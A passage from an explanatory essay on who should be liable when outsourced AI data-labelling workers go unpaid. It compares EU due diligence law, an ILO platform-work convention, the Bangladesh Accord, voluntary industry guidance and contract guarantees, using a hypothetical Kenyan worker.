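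If Amina lived in Lisbon and worked for a similar outsourcing firm there, she might therefore be able to claim her wages from the platform. She still couldn't claim them from the AI company, because the directive treats it as the platform's customer.

The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, adopted a global treaty, the *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy*, on 12 June 2026. It covers online work as well as deliveries and taxi rides, and applies to self-employed workers. Platforms must tell workers how automated systems affect their work. When such a system reduces someone's access to tasks, withholds pay or closes an account, that person can ask for a written explanation or, in some cases, a review. Countries must also decide which duties belong to the platform and which to its intermediaries.

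De Stefano (2026), a law professor who advised the workers' side in the treaty negotiations, argues in *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)* that a proper review needs a person who can change the decision. The treaty requires only "appropriate human involvement", so governments may disagree with him. Several of the most disputed articles, including the one on reviews, came out of private talks between the employers' and workers' representatives, so courts have little record of what the negotiators meant.

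The ILO adopted its convention on platform work by 406 votes to 8. De Stefano reports 36 abstentions, while Littler's *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers* reports 38 and adds that the United States voted against. The convention binds only countries that ratify it and takes effect a year after the first two do, so it can't be in force anywhere before June 2027. It also leaves the disputes about pay and employment status unsettled, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *From invisibility to protection*.

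If Kenya ratified the treaty, Amina would gain some protection even as a self-employed worker. For example, her contract should "preferably" come under the law of the country where she works, which would make it harder for a platform to send her to a court in California. The treaty gives the AI company no comparable duties. It defines an intermediary as a company between the platform and the worker, and the AI company is on the other side of the platform. A company that ran its own platform, as Amazon did with Mechanical Turk, would be easier to hold responsible.

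### How the Bangladesh Accord bound the brands

After the Rana Plaza collapse in 2013, clothing brands signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, a five-year contract with two global union federations and several Bangladeshi unions. More than 200 companies eventually joined, and the Accord covered about 1,600 factories. The brands paid for independent engineers to inspect the factories and publish the results. They also gave the Accord the names of all their Bangladeshi suppliers, including subcontractors, which it published in a single list that didn't show which factory supplied which brand.

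Under the Accord, a factory that refused to make repairs lost its business with every brand that had signed. In return, the brands had to pay prices high enough for factories to afford the repairs, and to maintain their orders from their main suppliers for the first two years. Workers were to keep their wages for up to six months if repairs closed a factory.

Unions could take a brand to arbitration and ask a court to enforce the result. They brought two cases in 2016, accusing brands of failing to make their suppliers carry out repairs on time. Both ended in settlements, and in the second case the brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, mostly for repairs.

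By 2018 the factories had fixed about 85% of the hazards that engineers found in the first inspections, though far fewer factories had completed every repair. It is hard to tell how much the threat of arbitration contributed. Walmart, Gap and other North American companies had refused to sign and set up their own programme, the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, which gave unions no power to take companies to arbitration. The Alliance reported that its factories had completed 93% of their repairs by the end of 2018. The two programmes covered different factories and counted their own repairs, so the figures don't show that the Alliance worked better. But they suggest that inspections, money and the threat of losing every major customer could achieve a lot without arbitration.

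AI companies could sign a similar agreement with data workers' unions. They would pay into a shared fund, declare all their contractors, and promise several months' notice before ending a large project. Auditors would check payments to workers instead of inspecting fire doors. If the outsourcing firm failed to pay Amina, her union could claim her pay from the fund or take the AI company to arbitration. This would work only if the platform had declared the firm and a union knew about her.

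It is also unclear why an AI company would sign. The brands joined after more than 1,100 people died in a building where some of the brands had placed orders. GIZ notes that the AI industry has no equivalent system of supplier disclosure, independent checks and enforceable commitments.

### Would legal responsibility hurt workers?

Ruto's argument that companies will take their work elsewhere has some basis. GIZ reports that Meta moved content moderation to Ghana after the Kenyan moderators organised, and data work is just as easy to move.

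Economists have measured the effects of outside pressure to raise standards in clothing and shoe factories. A 2010 study by Ann Harrison and Jason Scorse found that activist campaigns in the 1990s targeting Indonesian suppliers of brands such as Nike raised wages without reducing total employment. The targeted factories were more likely to close, but the surviving ones hired enough people to offset the lost jobs. In a later experiment with 84 Bangladeshi factories, Laura Boudreau found that workplace safety committees became more effective when the Alliance's buyers enforced a law on them. She did not detect a drop in employment, wages or productivity.

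Neither study tested a rule that made buyers pay a supplier's debts, and both involved factories that couldn't move quickly. A law that made the AI company guarantee wages in every country where its contractors worked should cause less relocation than one that applied only in Kenya. The company couldn't avoid the guarantee by moving work from Nairobi to Accra, although it might still prefer countries with lower wages.

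The paperwork could also fall on small suppliers. A large client with a legal duty to investigate may send every contractor a long questionnaire, and an outsourcing firm with 20 employees might receive a different one from each client. According to DLA Piper's *Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive*, one aim of the 2026 amendment is to limit such burdens on smaller businesses. The Accord dealt with this by having one set of inspectors for all the brands, which seems better than not questioning suppliers at all.

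A client that discovers a problem may also leave instead of fixing it. A due diligence law can make leaving attractive, because a company with no Kenyan supplier has no Kenyan risks to report. The EU directive tries to prevent this by requiring companies to consider whether leaving would do more harm than staying. Chain liability is less vulnerable to this problem because the AI company would still owe for work done before it left. But it wouldn't have helped the Sama workers who lost their jobs when Meta ended its contract. They needed a longer notice period or a commitment to keep buying, like the brands' two-year promise in Bangladesh.

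Direct employment could exclude some people. An AI company might hire 200 permanent staff in Nairobi but not someone in a war zone who can work only three hours a week. Oskarina Fuentes, who works for five platforms, could hardly be a full-time employee of all of them.

A California law that took effect in 2020 made it harder for companies to treat workers as self-employed. In 2024, Liya Palagashvili and colleagues at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute, estimated that the law reduced self-employment in the affected occupations by about 10% and total employment by about 4%. These estimates are less certain because the pandemic began two months after the law took effect. Still, they are a good reason to prefer rules that guarantee data workers payment for the work they have done over rules that require them all to be employees.

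### What voluntary guidance can do

The Partnership on AI is a nonprofit that Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft helped found in 2016. Its *Responsible AI Starts with the Data Supply Chain* announces final versions of two tools for companies that buy data work. One helps these companies question vendors about how they treat workers, and the other lists what the companies should monitor and publish. The Partnership also supports a working group, run by the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility, that plans to assess human rights across the sector.

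Voluntary guidance can be more specific to data work than a law written mainly with factories in mind, and companies can start using it immediately. If the AI company had used it, the company might have asked the platform who was doing the work and whether they were being paid. But Amina would have no claim if the company never asked, or if it ignored a bad answer.

Other voluntary schemes have similar weaknesses. The Responsible Business Alliance, an industry group that began in electronics, has a code of conduct that covers subcontractors, but GIZ finds that the code lacks the incentives and enforcement to make companies follow it. B Corp, a certificate for socially responsible businesses, used to require an overall score of 80 out of 200, so a company could offset poor treatment of workers with good environmental practices. The organisation behind it announced minimum standards in each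 area from 2026.

An AI company can make its promises enforceable without a new law. Its contract with the platform could guarantee the wages of everyone lower in the chain and let those workers enforce the guarantee themselves, which many legal systems allow. The platform would then have a good reason to check that the Nairobi firm was paying Amina. The AI company could also withhold part of the platform's fee until it had proof that the workers had been paid.

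### Paying the worker doesn't explain the model

Even if Amina recovers her $700, the public may learn nothing about how her choices affected the chatbot. A wage claim requires evidence of her hours, her pay and the companies involved, but not the labelling guidelines, so a judge would have no reason to ask whether the Nairobi firm had reworded a rule about contested moral questions.

Chain liability would give the AI company a reason to find out which subcontractors it was using, since it might have to pay their debts. That would supply one item in a provenance record. But the company could pay everyone on time and still keep the guidelines, the discarded answers and its engineers' later changes secret. It would have to disclose those only under a separate rule about training data, or to an auditor with the right to see them.
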